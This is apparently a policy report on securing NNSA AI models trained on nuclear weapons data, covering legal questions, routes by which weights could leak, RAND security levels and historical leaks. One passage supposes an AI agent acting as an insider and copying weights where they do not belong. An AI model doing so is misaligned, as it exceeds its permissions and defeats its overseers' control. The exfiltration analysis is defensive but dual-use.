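Zhang and Henderson think the second of these might be easy to show, because companies have published warnings about nuclear risks from their own models. In their reading, Warren also inferred the editors' state of mind from the danger of the article. However, the court found that officials had called the editors and then met them to explain the danger before the government sued. A company that had received no such warning would have a better defence. If public warnings did count against companies, the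 most candid ones would face the greatest legal risk, which would discourage companies from publishing them.

A company cannot easily check whether its model has produced secret information, because the correct answers are classified. Anthropic has therefore worked with NNSA, which began testing Claude 3 Sonnet for dangerous nuclear information in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The two later built a tool to distinguish questions about reactors from attempts to learn about weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

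Private arrangements like this may work for a few large companies, but Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and give smaller developers a way to get their models checked. They worry most about models whose weights anyone can download, since nobody can recall the copies. They also warn that the Act may override state laws on the same risks. They doubt that restricting information will work if ordinary people have models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets, and suggest that governments may need to concentrate on later steps.

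### Free speech and vagueness

NNSA faces little First Amendment difficulty in keeping its own weights secret. The First Amendment question is harder when a private developer wants to publish weights that the government considers secret.

Mark and Scher think weights are probably not protected speech. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, which a federal appeals court declined to treat as speech in a 1999 encryption case. That ruling is not binding, but the comparison is reasonable, since nobody publishes weights for people to read. Trevino and Nikolich (2026) also argue in *Securing the Weights* that sharing weights is conduct, not speech.

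This argument could work against the government. To show that the weights are secret, the government would have to prove that they reveal design information. Stronger proof would make it easier for the developer to argue that publishing the weights communicates that information, much as Morland's article did.

Mark and Scher expect courts to give more protection to AI research and to text that people produce with a model. To block publication in advance, the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Warren thought the hydrogen bomb article met that test, but a rough answer from a chatbot might not.

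Another objection is that the Act is too vague. A criminal law should let people know what it forbids, and "all data concerning" weapon design, read literally, could include much of a physics textbook. Warren found the Act clear enough as applied to Morland's article, and the department's list of presumptions now narrows it further. But developers still have no public standard for deciding when a model's billions of weights contain a weapon design. The objection is therefore stronger for a commercial model than it was for the magazine, though it is weak for a model that NNSA has deliberately trained on records already marked as Restricted Data.

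### Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States also has obligations to other countries under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Article I forbids them to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. It also forbids them "in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire such weapons.

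Weights are not a nuclear weapon, so the ban on transfers would not apply, but the ban on assistance could. If the United States deliberately gave a weapons model to a country without nuclear weapons, and the model helped that country build one, it would be hard to argue that this was not assistance.

An ordinary unintended leak, such as theft by a spy, probably would not breach Article I, even if poor security made it possible. "Assist", "encourage" and "induce" normally describe deliberate acts by a government. However, the treaty does not explicitly require intent, and "in any way" is broad. If NNSA knew that another state was copying a model and did nothing, other governments could argue that its inaction amounted to assistance.

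The ban on assistance also covers only help to non-nuclear-weapon states, so it would not apply to a leak that helped China or Russia improve its warheads. India, Pakistan and Israel have nuclear weapons but count as non-nuclear-weapon states under the treaty, because none of them had exploded a device before 1967. Deliberately helping any of them make more weapons would therefore breach Article I.

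## How could the weights leave a classified network?

NNSA runs its AI models on classified computers that Williams describes as air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to the internet. An air gap keeps out most hackers, but people still have to carry software in and results out, and it doesn't stop anyone who already works on the classified side. Weights could therefore leave with a dishonest employee, through a tampered product or by mistake. They could also leave with official approval, if a reviewer wrongly decided that a model held no secrets.

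### Why a model is easier to take than an archive

At two bytes per weight, a model with 7 billion weights fills 14 gigabytes, so it fits on a memory card. A LoRA adapter with 40 million weights would fill only 80 megabytes. The classified library at Los Alamos, by contrast, holds tens of millions of items, many on paper or film. Scans of ten million of these, at an assumed 5 megabytes each, would fill 50 terabytes, about 3,600 times the size of the model.

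A few well-chosen reports from the archive would be smaller than the model and more reliable, but a thief would have to find them and get permission to open them. Training gathers the lessons of many reports into one file.

Having everything in one file also helps the defender. In a study of how to protect weights, the US research organisation RAND (2024) points out that most people can use a model without reading the file. A laboratory can therefore restrict access to weights more tightly than access to documents its staff need to read. RAND also counts size as a protection, because the largest commercial models fill terabytes and are hard to copy unnoticed. Size would give NNSA much less protection for a surrogate or a small fine-tuned model.

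Once someone has copied a model, the laboratory has no way to find or delete the copies. It may not notice the theft for years, because the original stays where it was. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. NNSA can retrain its model, but the stolen copy would still contain information about warheads that the United States expects to keep for decades.

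### The routes out

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 methods an attacker might use to obtain weights, most of which attackers have already used. For NNSA, these methods amount to a few routes, and an air gap defends well against only one of those routes.

An air gap, which keeps a network disconnected from outside networks, protects against remote intrusion. A hacker abroad cannot log in, and malicious software that gets inside has no easy way to send anything back. The protection is incomplete, however. RAND lists access to air-gapped networks among its attack methods, and it names Iran's nuclear programme as one of the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. Such operations take a great deal of money and preparation, so only a few states are likely to attempt them.

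An air gap does little to stop an insider. Someone whose job includes making backups may be able to copy the weights without breaking any technical rule, so guards, searches and bans on personal devices matter more against insiders than the air gap does. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about a lot, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant danger.

The insider could also be an AI system. Thiergart (2025) argues in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, that AI companies should treat their own models as a new type of insider threat. An agent that can read the weights and move files might put a copy where it does not belong. The air gap helps in this case, because the copy would still be inside the classified network.

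Suppliers are harder to keep out because a classified computer needs chips, software and repairs. If an attacker tampers with a product before delivery, staff will carry it across the air gap themselves. Even if the gap stops the product from sending anything out, the product could weaken the controls on insiders. NNSA now depends on Amazon, OpenAI and Nvidia as well as its older suppliers, and a vendor that kept a copy of a fine-tuned model would be holding weapons data outside NNSA's defences.

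Weights could leave by mistake because every air-gapped network still has some data moving on and off it. Scientists publish unclassified results, laboratories send files to factories, and new software has to come in. The air gap offers no protection if somebody approves the wrong file for transfer. This mistake is easier to make with weights, because a reviewer may recognise a warhead drawing in the wrong folder, but a secret model's weights look much like a harmless model's.

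According to Keating, the weights of OpenAI's o3 model arrived at Los Alamos in locked briefcases under armed guard in May 2025, three months before the Venado supercomputer moved to a classified network. The weights contained no weapons data, so the guards were protecting a company's property. A model that NNSA had trained on weapons data should get at least as much protection when it leaves, but an employee who had mislabelled it would not know that it needed any.

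The last route is the release of a derived model. A laboratory might want to give a factory or a university a smaller version of a classified model. It could make one by distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. Those answers may pass secrets to the new model even though it was never trained on a secret document. A surrogate for what looks like general physics poses a similar problem if its training runs used settings that designers had calibrated against a nuclear test.

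An air gap does not protect against this route, because the laboratory sends the file out on purpose. Nobody would be looking for a theft, because none would have occurred. Testing helps, but the experiments with novels showed that a clean result is only weak evidence that the file is safe to release.

### RAND's security levels

RAND's study also defined five security levels for weights, each meant to protect against a stronger attacker than the last. The table lists a few of the measures RAND suggested for each level.

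| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor log-in |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, logs of all sensitive use |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Use only through an interface that makes copying harder, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
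| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

In 2024 RAND wrote that reaching level 5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Its experts agreed closely about the first two levels and much less about the last two. Some thought the level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

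Later assessments suggest commercial developers have moved slowly. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads a task force of about 40 people working towards level 5, estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing level 2 or getting to level 3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a mid-2026 analysis, places them broadly at level 3, though it notes Anthropic had adopted at least one measure from level 4. It also describes a reported breach in April 2026, when an unauthorised group reached an unreleased Anthropic model through access the company had given a contractor.

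In December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites two people familiar with the matter who put both companies at or just below level 3. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same rating, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts them below level 3. By all three accounts, neither company is close to level 5, and no public evidence shows that any other developer has reached it. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, lead author on RAND's study, proposes a national effort to reach that level.

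These ratings matter to NNSA even though the companies' models contain no weapons data. A stolen adapter is useless without the model it modifies. If NNSA fine-tunes a commercial model by training an adapter, a state that has already stolen the original model from the company needs only the small adapter file from NNSA.

No public rating of NNSA's classified networks on this scale seems to exist. NNSA probably protects its networks better than the companies protect theirs, because it has cleared staff and armed guards and doesn't have to serve millions of customers online. But RAND's fifth level calls for protection equal to that for Top Secret intelligence, and NNSA authorised its new cloud for Secret-level Restricted Data. The two sets of rules differ, so the labels alone don't show which is stricter. It would still be rash to assume that NNSA has reached a level that RAND thought nobody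 could reach in 2024.

### What intruders have reached at NNSA

Hackers have broken into NNSA's networks several times, but in the cases made public they are not known to have reached classified information. The first of the recent cases came to light in December 2020. Attackers had hidden malicious code in SolarWinds software that many US agencies used to manage their networks. A spokesperson confirmed that the attack had affected NNSA's business networks, according to The Hill's *Energy Dept., nuclear agency breached as part of massive cyberattack*. The Department of Energy, which was still investigating, stated in *DOE Update on Cyber Incident Related to Solar Winds Compromise* (2020) that the code had stayed on business networks and had not affected the department's essential national security functions.

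The next intrusion used flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, and began to affect the department, including NNSA, on 18 July 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) cites a person with knowledge of the matter who knew of no loss of sensitive or classified information. The department said the attack had hit only a small number of systems, according to Cyber Daily. Microsoft said three Chinese groups had exploited the flaws from as early as 7 July, according to Salem's *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says*.

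Hackers also used SharePoint flaws to enter the Kansas City National Security Campus, which makes about 80 per cent of the non-nuclear parts in the stockpile, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *Foreign Hackers Breached a US Nuclear Weapons Plant Via SharePoint Flaws*. It is unclear whether this was separate from the intrusion NNSA had already acknowledged. The attackers reportedly reached only office computer systems, not the plant's machinery (Eberly, *U.S. Nuclear Supply Chain Exposed in Cyberattack on Key Facility*). An NNSA spokesperson said the agency knew of no sensitive or classified information that the attackers had compromised, according to Expert Insights' *US Nuclear Weapons Plant Breached By Foreign Hackers*. A security firm quoted in the same article suspected Chinese groups but could not rule out Russian ones.

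Accounts also disagree about whether the attack came before Microsoft released its patches. ExecutiveBiz's *Foreign Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws to Breach US Nuclear Weapons Plant* dates the attack to 18 July, a day before the release, so the plant could not have installed them yet. The report that Slashdot quotes dates it to August, when the plant would have had at least twelve days to install them.

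Each outcome is what one would expect if the separation between business and classified networks had worked. This is only limited reassurance because officials were describing what they knew at the time, and RAND notes that advanced attackers usually stay inside a network for years before anyone finds them.

In June 2023, September 2023 and February 2024, staff at the Kansas City plant without the right clearance or a need to know received classified information. Honeywell, the contractor that runs the plant, reported the three incidents itself, and the DOE Office of Enforcement (2024), which investigates breaches of the Energy Department's rules, opened an investigation. The government and Honeywell settled the matter in August 2025 (Department of Energy, *Settlement Agreement, Honeywell Federal Manufacturing and Technologies, LLC*, 2025). Neither document explains what the information was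 or how it got out, but the department has not blamed a hacker. Of the incidents covered here, only these three are known to involve classified information, and in each it reached the wrong employees. This suggests that NNSA should worry about insiders and mistakes at least as much as about hackers.

### What auditors have found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, published the audit that comes closest to covering the weapons computers, *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022). The audit checked whether NNSA and its contractors followed six basic practices, such as assigning clear responsibility for risks and continuously monitoring for new ones. On the systems used for weapons design, NNSA had fully adopted four of the six practices and its contractors only three. On the systems that control factory equipment, NNSA had fully adopted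 none.

GAO also found that the contractors varied in how well they checked their subcontractors' security, and three of the seven did not believe they were responsible for checking it. NNSA has since satisfied GAO on all nine of its recommendations, largely by issuing new strategies, directives and guidance, though these do not guarantee that every site complies.

More recent findings from the Energy Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, are mostly about unclassified systems. *The Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2025) concluded that the department, including NNSA, had dealt with some earlier weaknesses. Sites had closed 19 of 63 recommendations from 2024, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Inspector General says NNSA fixed some weaknesses in unclassified cyber program* (2025). *Weaknesses Identified With the Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity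 Program* (2026) reported 33 findings across the department, 13 of them repeated from earlier years. These reports don't show that the classified networks have the same weaknesses, although the same contractors run both.

In *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025), the inspector general traced part of the problem to how the department runs its security. No central office can see activity across all the networks. Some contractors still measure themselves against outdated requirements, and some sites have resisted instructions from headquarters as "unfunded mandates". The report also called on the department to set up a comprehensive framework for governing AI. NNSA is therefore making plans for models trained on its most sensitive records while the department is still working out who is responsible for AI.

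### From isolated machines to a shared cloud

NNSA opened a classified cloud in June 2026 to address the problem of scattered systems. It argues that laboratories and factories working on the same weapon should be able to use the same tools at the same time. At Amazon's conference that month, Williams also argued that the government would fall behind if it kept procurement cycles of five to seven years, FedScoop reported.

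Moving to the cloud could also improve security. The 2025 SharePoint flaws affected only organisations that ran the software on their own servers, according to Quartz, and the department said its wide use of Microsoft's cloud had limited the damage. A cloud provider can repair every customer's software at once, while a dozen separate sites may take weeks. Fast repairs matter more each year. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between discovering a software flaw and confirming a way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. A shared system would also give NNSA the central view of its networks that the inspector general found missing across the department.

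This argument is weaker for a classified cloud than for an ordinary one, since repairs still have to cross the air gap. And a shared cloud puts more people on the same side of the gap. Suppose that each person who can copy a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it in a given year, whether on purpose or by accident, and that the risks are independent. With *n* such people, the chance of at least one leak in the year is

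1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

If each person with permission to copy the weights independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be about 0.3 per cent with 30 people and about 26 per cent with 3,000. The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, and connecting a site to the cloud need not give anybody there permission to copy weights. But the calculation shows why the number of people with that permission can matter more than how trustworthy each one is. Some of RAND's experts thought that weights could not be secure unless a developer cut this number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

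NNSA says the cloud still maintains the boundaries that its mission requires, but it has not explained how those boundaries work or whether weights may cross them. It would probably be best to share the tools and keep the most sensitive weights where they are. Factory engineers need a common way to exchange drawings, but few need a surrogate model of a complete warhead. Williams warns that agencies that build silos will fall behind industry. He may well be right about software, but weights cannot be recalled once they leak, so some isolation is worth the delay.

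### Protecting the weights

The laboratories' oldest protection is to share information only with people who need to know it. Fine-tuning blends documents together, so keeping to this rule would mean training separate models for separate projects. Thiergart thinks the extreme separation typical of secret government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. Weapons designers are used to such separation, but it would prevent NNSA from having a model that can combine knowledge from all three laboratories, which is part of what it wants from AI.

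A laboratory can also limit copying by letting staff send questions to a model without access to the file behind it, and by requiring two people to approve any exception. Hardware can also limit how fast data leaves the machine. At 1 megabyte an hour, a 2-terabyte commercial model would take about 228 years to copy out, the 14-gigabyte model about 19 months, and the 80-megabyte adapter just over three days. RAND's experts disagreed about such limits, and both sides could be right, depending on the size of the model. Some considered the limits extremely useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and would get in the way of legitimate work.

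Weights are also exposed while a computer is using them. RAND's experts strongly agreed on the value of confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while it is being processed, but in 2024 they did not think it was ready for regular use. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, suggests protecting weights with dedicated hardware in sensitive national security settings where existing methods may not be enough.

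Logging can reveal a theft in progress and help the laboratory establish afterwards what it has lost, though it does not prevent the theft. RAND recommends recording all sensitive use of the weights and, at level 4, protecting the records with hardware so that an intruder cannot erase them. NNSA would also need to log questions and answers, because an employee who can't copy a model may still learn a great deal by questioning it for months, or use its answers to train an imitation.

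Smaller models built for one task, such as simulating one physical process, would reduce the damage from any single theft. But small files are easier to steal, and a laboratory with fifty models has more to track. It would need an inventory of every model, including copies, adapters and distilled versions, similar to the one *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends to AI companies. The laboratory could also use the inventory to find and delete unused models.

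## What do past leaks of weapons codes and designs show?

No one is publicly known to have stolen an AI model trained on weapons data. The nearest evidence comes from people who copied weapon designs and codes. Those leaks probably saved the Soviet Union and China some time, though nobody can say exactly how much. Libya got no visible benefit from a warhead design because it lacked the skills and factories to use it. Once designs became computer files, investigators could no longer tell how many copies existed.

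### Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project

Soviet intelligence had several sources inside the Manhattan Project, the American and British effort that built the first atomic bombs. For a couple of years, Moscow learned about the project mainly from spies in Britain, according to an oral history from the Nuclear Museum. The best-known spy, the German-born physicist Klaus Fuchs, had offered to spy for the Soviets by the time he became a British citizen in 1942. In late 1943 he joined a group of British scientists going to Los Alamos, according to Pruitt.

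Historians had long known of three Soviet spies at Los Alamos. In 2019 Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes named a fourth, Oscar Seborer, an engineer who passed on information about the bomb's design between 1944 and 1946. His role had stayed hidden for 70 years, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, much sooner than Americans had expected. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* reports that the physicist Leo Szilard told Congress in October 1945 that a Soviet bomb might take six years, and that the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz wrote in 1946 that it would take five. Both forecasts point to 1951, two years after the actual test, and that gap is one estimate of how much Soviet spies contributed. In 1994 the Federation of American Scientists also cited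 estimates that spies had saved Soviet scientists about two years.

The match is weaker evidence than it seems. Bethe and Seitz had to guess how good Soviet scientists were and how much uranium they could get. If they guessed too low, their forecast could have been two years off even without spying. Other physicists expected the Soviets to take even longer, and using their forecasts would make it appear that spying saved more time.

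Historians still argue over how much the Soviet bomb owed to spies and how much to Soviet science. Mark Kramer, a historian of the Cold War, thinks espionage helped Soviet scientists "a lot more than they were willing to acknowledge", mainly by steering them away from false leads, according to RallyPoint's *Historians Find Another Spy in the U.S. Atomic Bomb Project*. Judge Warren worried about the same kind of help in the *Progressive* case, though it saves time only for a country that is already working on a weapon.

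### The Cox Report and the W88

In May 1999 the Cox Report, written by a congressional committee chaired by Christopher Cox, accused China of stealing design information on seven of America's most advanced nuclear warheads. It concluded that the thefts had put China's design information "on a par with our own" and warned that stolen weapons codes could further speed up China's work.

Most of the public evidence concerned the W88, a compact warhead that American submarines carry. In 1995 a Chinese stranger gave the CIA a secret Chinese document that contained classified facts about the warhead. The CIA later came to believe that Chinese intelligence had sent the stranger, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The China Problem*. Why China would reveal its own spying is still unknown.

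US intelligence agencies made narrower claims than the Cox Report did. Their best estimate was that China had obtained design information on two warheads, the W88 and the older W70, and other classified information on four more, according to the Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective*. Director of Central Intelligence George Tenet reported that espionage had "probably accelerated" China's work on future weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2000). But the agencies did not know whether China had any blueprints, and they could not separate what it learned by spying from what it learned from publications, press leaks, foreign scientists and its own research.

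The most detailed rebuttal came from Stanford University. In *The Cox Committee Report*, Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) accepted that China might have obtained secrets but doubted that they were worth much. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who had advised Los Alamos during the war, wrote the chapter on warheads. He noted that China had tested a device that might use principles similar to the W88's, but experts believed it was larger and nothing like a copy. He argued that a country with some facts and no drawings could borrow ideas but not reproduce the weapon.

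Panofsky thought stolen codes would help even less. They contain many adjustments that designers made to fit particular American weapons, so they are a poor guide to other designs. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, added that no responsible designer would stockpile a weapon based on foreign codes, because such codes are always incomplete and might contain deliberate errors. Some of the codes that Cox listed as stolen were ordinary reactor-engineering programs, available worldwide.

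Panofsky mainly argued that China had signed the test ban in 1996 and could not trust a new design without testing it. This is persuasive for anything China stole after it stopped testing. But the intelligence agencies dated the W88 leak to between 1984 and 1988, so China would have had at least eight years to test ideas from it.

He also argued that a compact warhead would hardly change the balance with the United States, because China had only about 20 missiles that could reach it and was unlikely to more than double that number in a decade. That argument is much weaker now, because China's force is many times larger.

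### Wen Ho Lee's tapes

Wen Ho Lee was a scientist in the Los Alamos division that designs thermonuclear weapons. Reno and Freeh (2000), then the attorney general and the director of the FBI, describe in *Statement for the Record* how he moved weapons files equivalent to 400,000 pages from the laboratory's classified computers to an unclassified system accessible from outside, then copied them onto ten portable tapes. The downloading took nearly 40 hours over 70 days. Investigators could not find seven of the tapes. Just before his plea hearing, Lee revealed that he had made copies, so 14 or more tapes might have been missing. He maintained that he had destroyed them.

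In December 1999 the government charged Lee with 59 crimes and held him in solitary confinement. Nine months later he pleaded guilty to one, and the government agreed to his release. Reno and Freeh insisted that they could still have proved all 59. They said the judge's rulings would probably have forced them to reveal nuclear secrets at a trial, and that they most wanted Lee to tell them what had happened to the tapes. An FBI agent had also had to correct his own false testimony about Lee. The judge, James Parker, told Lee that he himself had been led "astray" by the executive branch.

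The government never produced direct evidence that Lee meant to harm the United States, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Memorandum Opinion* (2000). The government also did not show that anyone else had received the tapes, so the case offers no evidence about what a recipient did with the codes. The case is useful because weapons designers argued in public, under oath, about what a recipient could have done with them.

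The tapes held the codes, data on how materials behave, and input files describing particular warheads. John Richter, who had designed weapons at Los Alamos for 40 years, had testified for Lee, and the press reported that he called 99 per cent of the material unclassified. At a U.S. Senate hearing in October 2000, he said he had meant only the codes. He agreed with Stephen Younger, a Los Alamos weapons scientist who had testified for the government, that some of the materials data could have come only from nuclear tests. He also agreed that the warhead designs were not in the open literature.

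They disagreed about what another country would gain. Younger thought that in the wrong hands the files could "change the global strategic balance". A country new to nuclear weapons could use them to design crude but effective ones without testing, and a country that already had weapons could maintain or improve them. He conceded that either country would still need skilled people and nuclear materials. He thought that even the codes contained a valuable secret, namely which simplifications are good enough. Designers need to know this because no computer can simulate every detail of a nuclear explosion, and outsiders could waste a great deal of time finding out.

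Richter compared the input files to part of a recipe. The file he had seen gave a warhead's dimensions but not the material specifications or manufacturing steps, which would fill a long shelf. He thought an established nuclear power would find the files interesting but keep building weapons its own way, so he rated the harm to the United States as marginal at worst. But he had also told Parker's court that the files could shift a regional balance of power.

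Other experts disagreed just as widely. Paul Robinson, another senior weapons physicist, said the tapes contained everything needed to build a working thermonuclear weapon, though he accepted that building one would not be easy. Walter Goad, a retired Los Alamos scientist, thought the tapes could help only a group already deeply engaged in weapon design, and only slightly. Parker found all the scientists credible and their opinions "radically divergent". Reno and Freeh objected that Lee's experts had admitted they had not reviewed the tapes.

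Even if Goad and Agnew were both right that beginners could not use stolen codes and experts would prefer their own, the codes could still help countries in between, which have enough expertise to run them but too few tests to calibrate their own. Their arguments assume that the recipient wants to build an American weapon. According to Time, foreign scientists could instead run the codes to judge the power of weapons they already had, without exploding them.

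The files were Secret Restricted Data, which the rules then allowed people to mail. NNSA's new cloud handles information at the same level.

### The Khan network's designs

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani nuclear engineer, ran a smuggling network that sold centrifuges and other equipment for enriching uranium. In late 2001 or early 2002, the network also gave Libya documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon. Albright (2008), in *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs*, identifies the design as that of a warhead China tested in 1966, and says Pakistan acquired the design from China in the early 1980s. He thinks Khan used it to persuade customers to buy his more expensive centrifuges.

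Libya told inspectors that it never worked on the design. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear programmes, found no sign that it had, and concluded that Libya could not design or make weapon components. Experts disagree about how useful the documents were. Albright describes them as a nearly complete set of blueprints and instructions. US officials told The Washington Times (2008) that the documents were primitive and incomplete, and that a Libyan attempt to explode a device based on them would probably have caused a serious accident.

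Libya's centrifuge program is more informative because Libya did try to use the technology it bought. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) says that Libyan technicians worked with a foreign expert from the early 1980s until 1992 without producing a working centrifuge. Around 1991 Libya also bought centrifuge designs and some parts from Khan, but officials decided that the information had not been worth the price. They reported their first successful test of a single centrifuge only in 2000, three years after Khan's network had delivered 20 assembled ones.

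The second set of designs turned up in Switzerland, where investigators in 2004 seized computers from Friedrich Tinner and his sons Marco and Urs, who had worked with Khan's network. The computers held more than 1,000 megabytes of encrypted files, including designs for smaller, more advanced weapons than the one in the design found in Libya. The Swiss government had no experts on nuclear weapons, so in 2006 it asked the IAEA for help.

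US and international investigators thought the plans closely resembled a weapon Pakistan had tested about ten years earlier, according to DNA India's *Khan's nuclear ring had advanced bomb design*. Pakistani officials told the IAEA that Khan had no access to such designs. Swiss authorities later destroyed the files under IAEA supervision, but UN officials could not rule out that someone had already shared them, according to HeraldNet's *Smugglers had design for nuke*. A senior IAEA official quoted by Albright thought others were bound to have copies. No public evidence shows whether Iran, North Korea or anyone else bought a copy.

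The IAEA was alarmed that much of the network's information, including weapon designs, was in electronic form, "enabling easier use and dissemination". The Tinner case shows that advanced designs had reached private middlemen with no weapons programme of their own, and that seizing their computers was not enough to contain the leak. It does not prove that the designs spread further.

### Iraqi documents on a government website

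In March 2006 the Bush administration set up a public website for documents captured in Iraq, which came from 48,000 boxes. Congressional Republicans had urged this, hoping to show how dangerous Saddam Hussein had been, according to *U.S. analysts had flagged atomic data on Web site* (Broad, 2006). The posted documents included roughly a dozen from Iraq's nuclear research before 1991, with diagrams and equations, according to *US posted Iraqi nuclear bomb documents on Internet* (The Daily Star, 2006).

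Scientists at an American weapons laboratory complained about sensitive nuclear information on a government website, and officials removed two documents. IAEA officials also protested. The government closed the site about two weeks after the scientists' complaint, when the New York Times reported that experts considered the documents a basic guide to building an atom bomb.

Secrecy News' *NY Times Story Leads to Shutdown of Iraqi Document Site* was sceptical, noting that people had made similar claims about many earlier disclosures, including the *Progressive* article, and that the basics of bomb construction had long been public. Bryan Siebert, a former head of classification at the Department of Energy, told the Times that many things about nuclear weapons were secret and should stay so (quoted in Singel (2006), *U.S. Reveals WMD Secrets*). Secrecy News agreed that some secrets remained,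 and a document that is mostly public knowledge can still contain a few. Nobody has shown that any reader used the documents, and the Iraqi scientists who wrote them never built a bomb.

The episode is better evidence about how well review works than about proliferation, because officials had checked the documents and cleared them for release. If reviewers can miss a problem in text and diagrams, they are more likely to miss one in a file of model weights.

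### How a model would differ

In these cases, how much leaked information helped a country depended on what it could already do. The Soviet Union had a large programme under way and may have saved two years, while Libya had paid for a design it could not use. The sample is biased, though, because it includes only leaks that came to light, and a country that gained a great deal from stolen secrets would have good reason to hide it.

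Judging a leak only by its first recipient can also understate the harm. Richter told the Senate that Fuchs gave American information to the Soviets, that Russia gave information to China and that China mentored Pakistan. Khan then passed a Chinese design to Libya. That design was not an American secret, but its spread shows how little control a government has over information it has shared or lost.

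A small stolen model would be as easy to pass on as the Tinners' files. Lee's 400,000 pages would take up a little over a gigabyte as plain text, about the same as the Tinners' files, and a LoRA adapter can be less than a tenth of that size. Lee downloaded his files over 70 days, but someone who stole a trained model would not need to gather the material, because the laboratory would already have done so to train it.

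The bigger difference is that a thief can use a model to predict how new designs would perform. Agnew and Richter argued that an established nuclear power would not want to build a foreign weapon, but much of this objection does not apply to a surrogate, because its users can enter their own designs. Panofsky's objection applies more strongly to a surrogate than to a stolen code. The code's adjustments fit particular American weapons, but it also contains general physics that an expert can inspect and correct. A surrogate contains no such physics, and a foreign design may fall outside the range it was trained on.

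A language model trained on decades of laboratory reports would in some ways be more like Fuchs than like any document he could have copied. A blueprint records what the designers chose, but seldom what they tried first and why it failed. Someone who had worked on the project could explain those failures, and Kramer's account suggests that much of espionage's value came from avoiding false leads. The model might be able to explain some of them too. Any number of people could also question copies of it for as long as they liked, whereas Fuchs's usefulness ended with his arrest in 1950.

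A country that got weapons information from an AI model would have more reason to doubt it than Fuchs's handlers had to doubt his. Agnew warned that stolen codes might contain planted errors, and language models make errors without anyone planting them. A country like Libya, with no codes or test results to check the model's answers against, might waste years on a wrong answer or cause the kind of accident that US officials feared.

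## Would stolen weights help another state build or improve a weapon?

How much a stolen model would help a state depends mostly on what that state already has. A state with no nuclear weapons would gain little, because its main problem is getting plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which no model can supply. A state with a few simple weapons could gain the most, since a model trained on American test data might partly replace tests it has never run. Russia and China would learn less that is new, but they are the best equipped to steal a model and use it. In every case, the theft matters only for what it adds to public science, the state's own simulations and publicly available AI models.

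### A state with no weapons

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, meaning plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Making it requires either uranium enrichment plants, or reactors and plants that separate plutonium from the used fuel. In the 1960s, staff at Livermore estimated that the reactor and processing plants would cost a small country about $60 million (roughly $600 million today), plus $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. They called plutonium production the major expense of the weapon, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents.

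Recent studies of AI agree that nuclear material is the main barrier. *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, concludes that lack of access to nuclear material holds back malicious actors more than lack of knowledge does. But the report covers theft and sabotage at civilian sites, and a government, unlike a terrorist group, can build plants to produce the material. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a study from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, also considers states. It surveyed specialists, 20 to 42 of whom answered each core question on nuclear weapons, and concludes that AI does not significantly reduce the overall cost or risk of a nuclear weapons programme.

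Computing was never much of a barrier to a simple bomb. In 1944, according to the sociologist MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, Los Alamos had new punched-card machines, but staff did not entirely trust them. A group of women, many of them scientists' wives, therefore spent weeks doing the arithmetic on hand-operated calculators, each handling one operation, such as adding or cubing. A cheap laptop now does more arithmetic in a second than they could have done in years.

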